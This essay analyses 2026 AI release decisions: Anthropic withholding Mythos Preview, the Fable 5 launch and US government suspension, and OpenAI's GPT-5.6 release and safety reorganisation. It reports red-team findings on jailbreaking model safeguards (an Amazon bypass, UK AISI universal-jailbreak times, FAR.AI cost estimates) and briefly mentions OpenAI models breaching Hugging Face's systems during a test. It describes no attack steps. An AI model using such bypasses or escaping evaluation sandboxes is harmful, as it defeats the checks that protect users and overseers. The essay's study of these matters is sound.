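Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, quotes the announcement's list of eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could scan their own and open-source programs. Outside testers, including government bodies, had access to the model to evaluate it.

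The partners could use Mythos Preview only for defensive cybersecurity. A bank in the programme could use it to look for security holes in its payment software, but not to write its reports. Anthropic said it would in return share what it learned with the whole industry. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic gave up whatever revenue a public release of its best model would have earned, and it did not estimate the amount when it explained the decision. The amount depends on how many customers wanted Mythos Preview at its likely price, how many of them used an older Claude model instead, and whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve them.

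### Whether any policy would have required it

Version 2.2 would not clearly have required the restriction either. In it, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a danger to keep assessing, but set no threshold and required no safeguards. It said the assessment would involve considering "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced hacking abilities. Project Glasswing, which came at least eleven months later, fits that description. Version 3.0, Anthropic's next main safety policy, left cyberattacks out, and GovAI notes that Anthropic gave no explanation. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the danger of cyberattacks.

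OpenAI's framework might have been more restrictive, because Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview comes close to OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. If OpenAI had built the model and rated it Critical, its policy would have required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework also covers cyberattacks. The system card's footnote does not mention that framework, so Anthropic has not ruled out that its legal duties influenced its decision to withhold the model.

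Version 3.0 could also have delayed Mythos Preview if Anthropic had found the model "highly capable" and itself clearly in the lead. The clause about competitors would then have required a strong safety argument before release. A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not do this, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

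Anthropic clarified the definition on 2 April, only five days before it announced the model. It explained that some readers had thought a model might qualify by doubling researchers' productivity, whereas the company meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Doubling the rate of progress is probably harder, because progress also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run. Anthropic says it was only making its original meaning clearer, and that may well be true. But it settled the definition while it was already using a model close enough to the threshold to raise the question.

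Anthropic took a similar approach to its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It conceded in the system card that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the people the threshold describes. It preferred to ask whether the model was as useful as constant access to a world-leading expert. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so in May. OpenAI had handled its disputed clause on GPT-5.3-Codex in much the same way two months before the system card. Anthropic had less to gain from its interpretation, because crossing the threshold would mainly have required it to extend protections it already had.

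### The complaint about a missed deadline

The LessWrong post argues that Anthropic probably broke one of the reporting rules in version 3.0 and may have broken another. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes that report's analysis. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models.

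Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, examines the risk that Mythos Preview might act against the company's intentions. Anthropic found the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The author considers the rule on public deployment the stronger part of the case. The launch partners had the model weeks before 7 April, and their software reaches most of the internet. If giving the model to 40 more organizations counted as a public deployment, the author sees no principled reason why giving it to the launch partners did not. One commenter answers that "public deployment" naturally means one that members of the public can use, so Mythos Preview never had one. Others reply that Anthropic had cited the rule in the system card, and that version 3.0 would otherwise have no rule covering a model given only to selected customers.

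The system card does not settle the matter. Anthropic says there that the rule applies when it releases a model, then calls Mythos Preview significantly more capable than its predecessor, as if the rule applied. In another footnote, it writes that the model "has not been released". The ordinary meaning of "public" favours the company, but Anthropic did not define the term and used it carelessly.

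The rule on internal use is harder to judge. If Anthropic had decided on 24 February that the model posed significant further risk, it would have had 30 days to publish its discussion, until around 25 March. The discussion appeared almost two weeks after that. But the 30 days start only when the company decides that the risk is significant, and version 3.0 sets no deadline for deciding. Anthropic could also argue that a very low risk is not significant, even if it is higher than before. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which answered that there was a strong case that the rule applied. The author disagreed with some of its reasoning and found the question unclear.

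Version 3.0 also automatically covers any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which might have settled the question. In the risk update, Anthropic says its staff use Mythos Preview widely in research and training, sometimes with little human involvement, and extensively as an autonomous agent. Anthropic again decides whether this counts as large-scale, "fully autonomous research".

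Nobody can show from the published text that Anthropic broke the rule on internal use, because the company controls when the countdown to the deadline starts. That is a serious defect in a rule meant to tell outsiders about risks inside the company. The delay itself probably did little harm. The author calls much of the argument nitpicking, but thinks that a company that can't follow its own checklist now will do worse when the decisions are harder.

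Anthropic has admitted small lapses before. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and its new policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2026, it changed the rules on reporting the risks of individual models between Risk Reports. In its list of revisions, Anthropic does not link that change to the complaint.

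### The same-day start

Anthropic published its first Risk Report along with version 3.0, on the day that staff began using Mythos Preview. The most capable model the report covered was Claude Opus 4.6. It included nothing about Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic had been worried enough about to give a special review.

The timing also meant that Anthropic did not have to decide whether Mythos Preview had passed the old policy's first threshold for AI research, the ability to fully replace a junior researcher. In early February, the company had found that Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than most. Under the old policy, version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that the model fell short of the threshold, it would have had to treat the model as past it and write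 a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the requirement to write that case.

There is no good evidence that Anthropic arranged the dates to avoid this. It could have kept the model out of the Risk Report less conspicuously by starting internal use a day later. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had separately promised to write sabotage risk reports on much stronger models, and the April risk update covers much of what the old policy would have required. The practical difference is that staff had been using the model for six weeks when the update appeared.

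Those weeks mattered because Anthropic found mistakes in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the development of Mythos Preview. It did not think the mistakes posed a significant danger with this model, but it wrote that the same standard of care would be insufficient for a more capable one. Anthropic put far more effort into keeping the model from the public than into the one-day review before its own staff could use it, although the policy's sabotage threshold mainly concerns use inside AI companies.

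### Judgement, policy or business

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's leaders saw what the model could do and decided that selling it to everyone would be reckless. The footnote supports this, and so does the policy's lack of any threshold for hacking. The company had also said on 2 April that it remained free to take measures the policy did not require, such as pausing development, whenever it thought them appropriate. The policy alone would not have prevented Anthropic from putting Mythos Preview on general sale.

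A defender of standing policies could answer that earlier policy work informed the judgement. Anthropic had spent more than two years testing models for dangerous abilities, building classifiers and arranging exemptions for trusted users, and much of that work was for its policy. The passage on tiered access in version 2.2 is the best evidence for this view, since it shows that the company had thought about this kind of release before it had a model that called for it. Internal documents showing that staff prepared restricted access because of that passage would make the evidence stronger. Without them, it is hard to rule out that any competent security team would have raised the alarm after watching a model break into web browsers, even without such a policy.

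Business reasons may have contributed too. Anthropic wrote that it withheld the model "largely" because of its hacking abilities, so it may have had other reasons. A shortage of computing capacity would have reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by restricting the model, and a model too dangerous to sell attracts publicity. Project Glasswing also gave some of the world's largest technology companies an early reason to depend on Claude.

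The terms of access suggest that a shortage of computing power was not the only reason Anthropic withheld the model. A company that was only short of computing power could have raised the price or limited each customer's use, without forbidding paying partners from using the model for ordinary work. A desire for publicity fits the terms better, because a strict limit makes the danger more believable, but it does not explain why Anthropic would give up general sales of its best model for long.

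Anthropic therefore seems to have decided who got Mythos Preview based on how dangerous it judged the model to be. The earlier policy work appears to have made a restricted release easier to organize, and business reasons may have made it cheaper. Someone in the LessWrong discussion suggested that Anthropic had first planned a public release and changed its mind. If launch plans from March confirmed that, they would show that concern about hacking changed the release decision.

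A restriction that rests on a company's judgement can also end when that judgement changes. When Anthropic explained its decision, it set no test that Mythos Preview or a similar model would have to pass before public release, and wrote only that the findings would inform later releases and their safeguards. When it later released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, the Responsible Scaling Policy contained no condition by which outsiders could judge whether the danger from hacking had become acceptable.

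## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: who got access, and who decided

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Later that month, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Neither company's voluntary safety framework called for these restrictions.

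### One model, two products

Anthropic offered the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to approved users as Claude Mythos 5, without some of those safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic writes that it had hoped since April to offer everyone this level of ability, provided it could build safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". By June it thought it had. It published test results to support that view but did not name a score the safeguards had to reach, so the release depended on the company's judgement, as the earlier restriction had.

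Fable 5's most important protection is a new set of misuse classifiers. In cybersecurity, they block attempts to exploit software flaws and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target or moving through its network. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about weapons. For Fable 5, it blocked most requests in both fields because it was worried about well-funded attackers and because the model had become good at practical scientific problems. In one test, the model beat specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without any training for the task. This skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The classifiers also screen for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model.

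When a classifier blocks a request in the chat app, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they arrange for another model to take over.

| Version | Who could use it | Cyber safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Any customer, from 9 June | On | On |
| Mythos 5 | Organizations that already had Mythos Preview, such as Project Glasswing partners, from 9 June | Off | On |
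| Planned biology programme | A small number of life-science researchers, within weeks | On | Off |

Anthropic did not publish criteria for joining the Mythos 5 group. It planned to let cybersecurity organizations apply, and to expand access "in consultation with the US government". US officials therefore had some influence over who could use the less restricted version before they intervened against both versions.

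Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy influenced the biology safeguards more than the cyber ones. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz reports from the system card that Anthropic treated the model as able to help people make known biological weapons. The company found that the model fell short of the threshold for new ones but called the decision close. In one exercise, two-person teams used Mythos 5 for 16 hours to produce plans that experts estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams of specialists. Mowshowitz thinks the model has probably reached the level of danger the threshold was meant to catch. Anthropic's decision may have made little practical difference, since it extended its biology protections for Fable 5 anyway.

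### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

Anthropic said that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of the blocked requests were harmless. The rate varied widely between users. Someone drafting contracts might never notice the classifiers, while a biologist would get Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 for most of their work. Biologists therefore had little reason to choose Fable 5, which Nolan (2026) reports cost twice as much.

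Mowshowitz calls the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, but he defends the trade-off. Anthropic was not going to offer the public an unrestricted Mythos 5, so the realistic alternative to losing Fable 5 in 5% of sessions was having only Opus 4.8 in all of them. The argument is persuasive if the safeguards were about as narrow as Anthropic could safely make them, but Anthropic said they were stricter than ideal because it had prioritized an early release over precision.

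Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attacks spread over many requests. The company promised not to train models on the data and to log each time staff viewed it. Because computing capacity was also limited, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June, then charge for it separately until the company had enough capacity.

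One safeguard was invisible to users. If a request seemed to be aimed at building a competing advanced model, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective instead of switching to Opus 4.8. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the 319-page system card, and an outcry followed. Within 48 hours, the company apologized and said it would make the intervention visible. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison welcomes the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop blocking these requests altogether.

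Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the intervention. Users who can see when a classifier blocks them can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but thinks secrecy was worse, because many more people would suspect Anthropic of tampering with their results than would be affected. Readers found the practice in the system card and got it changed, which shows that a system card can influence a product even when it comes out on launch day.

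### The order of 12 June

After the launch, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Officials and Anthropic spoke by phone on Friday 12 June, and the company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. that day.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users but kept its other models available. Anthropic had based its access tiers on intended use, such as defending software or studying disease, whereas the government based its restriction on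 citizenship.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert cited by the newspaper Dawn said the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that it applied to AI models that customers use remotely, because export rules do not generally cover remote access. Nobody seems to have tested this in court. Anthropic complied, as the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not.

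### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. A senior official gave a second reason in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and claimed that Anthropic had not taken the government's concerns seriously. Officials also told the outlet that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

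Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its statement of 12 June, it said it had seen the technique identify a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But the company found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

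If Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. The company named the models it had tested, so a false claim would have been risky while it was negotiating with officials who also had Amazon's report. The government has not published evidence of anything worse. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and outsiders would need the report to repeat it.

The two sides also disagree about the phone calls. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that Anthropic had dismissed the government's first warnings. A source close to the company said officials had given no details and had asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Another told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 before launch and had approved its release. These are all anonymous accounts from people with an interest in the dispute, and they don't establish whether Anthropic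 was careless or the government was hasty.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They had a professional interest in keeping a useful tool, but they were also among the people best able to judge whether the reported weakness mattered.

The government had an argument that did not depend on how serious Amazon's finding was. If a model could be valuable to a foreign military, officials might want to control who used it even when its safeguards worked well. This would explain why they also restricted Mythos 5, whose cyber safeguards were already off, so nobody needed a bypass. It also fits the order in which the models returned.

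### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government let a known group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 had more safeguards than Mythos 5 but stayed offline until 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

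While Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, then, it made the product worse for paying customers in order to block something that many other models would do anyway.

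Anthropic explains such decisions with the idea of a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still cannot reach anything dangerous. The company says Amazon's technique falls within that margin. A wide margin makes minor bypasses less harmful but easier to find, because the model is supposed to block more harmless requests. Someone who counts every bypass as a failure will therefore find more failures in a cautiously designed product.

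To avoid another argument of this kind, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

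If Anthropic's tests are correct, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, so the standard Anthropic proposed supports its own side of the dispute. The criterion is still sensible, because there is little reason to recall one product for an ability that competitors still sell.

The government also attached conditions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if the company did not meet the conditions or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Bove points out that the company was preparing to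 go public, which gave it a commercial reason to avoid a longer dispute.

### How well safeguards hold up against experts

The dispute was partly about how much protection anyone can expect from safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of the institute's red team, reported that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the same month, gives a similar 40-fold difference for certain kinds of request.

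The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. This took about five hours of work for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for some other harmful content. Differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted, so Davies concluded that protection comes from engineering effort and does not improve automatically as models become more capable.

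The institute has also jailbroken later models. According to CNAS (2026), a think tank on national security, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours in April 2026. It developed a jailbreak for single questions to Fable 5 within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts by itself. Penligent, a security company, cites OpenAI's system card as saying that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests before the GPT-5.6 launch. OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks it had received, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

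CNAS's account of Fable 5 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. In its launch post, Anthropic had said only that the institute had "made progress towards one". CNAS's account and Anthropic's claim could both be true if the institute's method worked on some long tasks but not on a wide enough range to count as universal. Anthropic's programme of paid outside testing had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, which suggests that a few highly skilled testers can matter more than many hours of testing.

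Cost is another way to measure resistance. FAR.AI, a research organization, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. For those two, FAR.AI estimated that an attacker could spend $14,000 without finding a universal jailbreak. The estimated cost of breaking the strongest models was more than 100 times that of breaking the weakest.

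FAR.AI published these results in late July, after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so they don't show how strong Fable 5 was when the government acted. The $14,000 figure is only a lower limit. The hypothetical attacker in Karnofsky's proposal for capability thresholds had about $50,000, and a criminal group or foreign government would have much more.

A larger automated study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), tested the two models on 7,826 harmful requests using four families of attack, with three other models voting on whether each apparent success was real. It found that both models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request alone hardly ever worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's earlier answers. A test that uses a fixed list of known tricks, such as the 30 public techniques that one of Anthropic's partners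 tried without success, can therefore make a model look safer than it would be against a persistent attacker.

These measurements support both Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was unusually well protected and the government's belief that someone would get past its safeguards. Good safeguards make an attack slower and more expensive, which gives the developer more time to detect it. A government would have to block every current model if it demanded complete resistance. To accept some risk, it would need to specify the minimum hours or dollars an attack must take for a model of a given ability, and no public standard set such a threshold.

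### The voluntary review

President Trump signed an executive order on releasing advanced models a week before the Fable 5 launch. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether their model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and then work with officials to choose those partners.

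The 30 days come before even a limited release, so general availability could be considerably later. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Taking part is voluntary, and the order explicitly states that its section on model releases must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or approval before launch.

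Agencies had 60 days to design the review, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5. Yet several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this launch would be the order's first test case. After the launch, officials imposed a licence requirement under a different law, which the order's promise of voluntary participation did not prevent.

The order and the export law became harder to separate in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified to Congress. He said companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's review process (S&P Global, 2026). A company could still decline the review, but it would have seen what happened to Anthropic.

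Kessler said the government had based its decision on Fable 5 on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He would neither confirm nor deny that the call took place. He also said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies when the government could set public rules for all of them.

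The government finished designing the voluntary review by early August but did not publish the design. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still confidential, and that neither companies nor the government had to release the results or say who had taken part. There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models to pass them. Those reasons do not apply to the deadlines, the rules for choosing partners or a company's right to challenge a decision.

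### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

OpenAI showed the government its launch plans and the abilities of its three GPT-5.6 models in advance. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, it released the models only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had requested this limit and that OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners, but OpenAI did not name them publicly.

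It is unclear how much influence officials had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the names with the government, while Quartz (2026) describes a "government-curated access list". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to confirm that officials influenced the list. TechCentral quotes him saying that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers."

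Altman's distinction is useful. Officials who test a model can point to a dangerous result, and the developer can fix the problem or dispute the finding. Officials who choose the customers also have power over which businesses get an early advantage. A security company that wasn't chosen would have to compete with those that were, without knowing why it had missed out. But someone has to decide who gets a model that is too dangerous to release to everyone but useful to defenders, and Anthropic had chosen its own Project Glasswing partners without publishing criteria. Government officials may know better than a company which hospitals, banks or power networks most need protection.

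OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not require such a narrow release. The company found that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical level for cybersecurity because the model could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack without help. At the High level, the framework allows deployment once the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks, and it was preparing to make the models generally available within weeks.

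OpenAI also wrote in the post that it had chosen strong safeguards and "a phased release" because tests could not capture every way someone might use the model. It may have planned a gradual launch before the government asked for one. But OpenAI wrote that the government's process should not become the "long-term default", which suggests that it would have started with more users if the decision had been its own.

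The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The disruption was much smaller than Anthropic's because OpenAI had consulted officials before the public release and only had to postpone access, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

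### When neither the policy nor the product decides

In both cases, the government changed who could use a model after the developer had decided how to release it. A stricter safety framework would not necessarily have protected Anthropic, which could have written a threshold for hacking, met every requirement and still received the same letter. But a published threshold would have given the two sides something specific to argue about, such as whether Amazon's technique gave attackers more help than the threshold allowed. Without one, Anthropic had to defend its general approach to safeguards.

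Product safeguards had more influence than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, though mostly on how the dispute ended. The government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic trained a new classifier and promised better monitoring. The negotiations over access were about the kinds of protection a launch team builds, and the policy does not appear in the publicly reported terms.

The government's intervention does badly on two of the tests for whether a standing policy decided a release, because officials had not written down in advance what kind of bypass would trigger a suspension, and outsiders cannot check the evaluation officials relied on. It passes the tests about changing a release and imposing a real burden, so it clearly had force. People who want authority outside the company usually hope for both force and a known rule, but in June 2026 the government had only force.

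Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by law. Such a process might also have stopped Fable 5, for example if it required a longer test by the UK AI Security Institute before launch. But Anthropic would have known the requirement beforehand, and other developers would have faced it too.

Companies have a strong reason to find out privately what officials want before each launch. That could improve safety, because government testers may find weaknesses in time to fix them. It could also lead developers to block far more harmless requests than necessary, because an official can shut down a product after seeing one embarrassing bypass, while the many users who lose legitimate help are less visible. Customers abroad have even less certainty. Some European lawmakers called the American power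 to cut off access a "kill switch", and foreign companies that build their business on one of these models cannot read the rules for when Washington might use that power.

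## OpenAI moves its safety teams into research, then releases GPT-6 Astra

On 10 July 2026, a day after OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available, Wired reported that the company was placing its safety teams under a research executive. Eight weeks after GPT-5.6, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Between the two releases, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI's decision on Astra could therefore have been influenced by its safety framework, the new reporting lines, or the breach.

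### The July reorganization

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the change in a memo to staff. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the release of GPT-4.1 without a system card, was leaving after about two years as head of safety systems. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, took over as interim head and reported to Glaese.

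PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes the reasons Chen gave in the memo. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them at shorter intervals, and that this had left it with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a public statement, he added that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

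This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The company had also dissolved two earlier teams, Superalignment and Mission Alignment, according to Gizmodo. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

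It is unclear whether any of them left because of a disagreement about safety. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its head of revenue left in the same period. But the departures were a loss whatever the reason, because people who have worked on several launches remember which objections the company overrode and what happened next.

### The dispute about the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's responsibilities, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity. The company reportedly described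 the change as streamlining before its share sale, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

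Both accounts describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk. The accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team, which is partly a question of terminology. For a launch decision, it matters more whether someone considers the risks together. For example, a model that is very good at hacking might disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to stop biological misuse, and a biologist and a security expert who each assessed only their own subject could both miss that.

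Jain could make such comparisons, but she also runs the rest of the safety organization. Engadget noted in July that OpenAI still employed a head of preparedness, hired earlier that year, but the spokesperson's statement named only Jain. The Safety Advisory Group is also supposed to consider all the tracked risks. The April 2025 framework does not require a separate preparedness team, so OpenAI could have disbanded the team without breaking its policy.

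### Reasons to combine safety and research

Some safeguards are only possible during training. The GPT-4o update became sycophantic because OpenAI had changed the mix of reward signals. A safety researcher working on those signals could have objected before there was a finished model to test. A reviewer who first sees the model shortly before launch can ask for filters, restrictions or a delay, but by then it is usually too late to change the training.

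OpenAI's account of Astra supports this argument. The company attributes the model's better behaviour to changes in training, from how it chose the earliest data to how it graded the model's answers during reinforcement learning. Researchers control those steps. They also control most of the computing power, and OpenAI's new monitoring uses a lot of it. An executive responsible for both research and safety can approve that use without having to persuade another department.

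The models caused the breach at Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a reviewer whose job was to approve finished products would have had nothing to review. Someone had to check how researchers isolated their tests from the internet, and that person needed to know which tests were running.

Chen's remark about shorter release cycles is more ambiguous. If OpenAI releases a major model every couple of months, a slow review by a distant department will delay everyone, and staff may come to see it as an obstacle. Closer cooperation would help. But a shorter cycle also leaves less time to investigate a worrying result, and releasing models less often is one way to solve that. The reorganization helps safety staff keep up with the release schedule but gives them no obvious power to change it.

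### Reasons to keep them apart, and the Challenger inquiry

The usual objection to putting safety teams inside research is that the people building a model can overrule the people reviewing it. A less visible danger is that nobody higher up finds out. Glaese could decide between a research deadline and another month of safety tests within her own organization, and the chief executive might see only the result. She may well favour the tests, because she led alignment work before her promotion, but her successor might not.

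The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-documented example of this danger. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. A presidential commission traced the accident to a failed seal in one of the booster rockets. In its report that June, the commission said engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned the evening before the launch that cold weather could stop the seals from working. They recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12°C).

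Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew to discuss it privately. According to testimony, one of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then reversed its recommendation, although its engineers disagreed. The officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the dispute.

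Nobody had invited a safety representative to the conference call. The commission also found that safety offices at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center reported to the organizations whose work they were supposed to check. It recommended a safety office independent of the shuttle programme, with a head who would report directly to NASA's administrator.

A written rule had also failed. After damage to a seal on an earlier flight, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal notice that staff had to resolve or waive a problem before the next flight. The manager of the booster project waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's last one, and senior officials did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

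The comparison with OpenAI is strongest on reporting lines. Glaese has two roles, as Thiokol's vice president of engineering did, and the people who check the models now work for someone who also has to produce them. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex partly resembles the waivers, because the company interpreted a safeguard requirement so that it did not apply. However, OpenAI published its interpretation on launch day, while NASA's waivers stayed inside the booster project.

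Other parts of the comparison do not hold. The Thiokol engineers who spotted the danger worked for the builder and understood the seals because they worked on them every day. Challenger is therefore also evidence for putting experts close to the work. The engineers lacked a way to get their warning past their own managers. A shuttle launch is also all or nothing, whereas OpenAI can release a model with some functions blocked and tighten the safeguards later.

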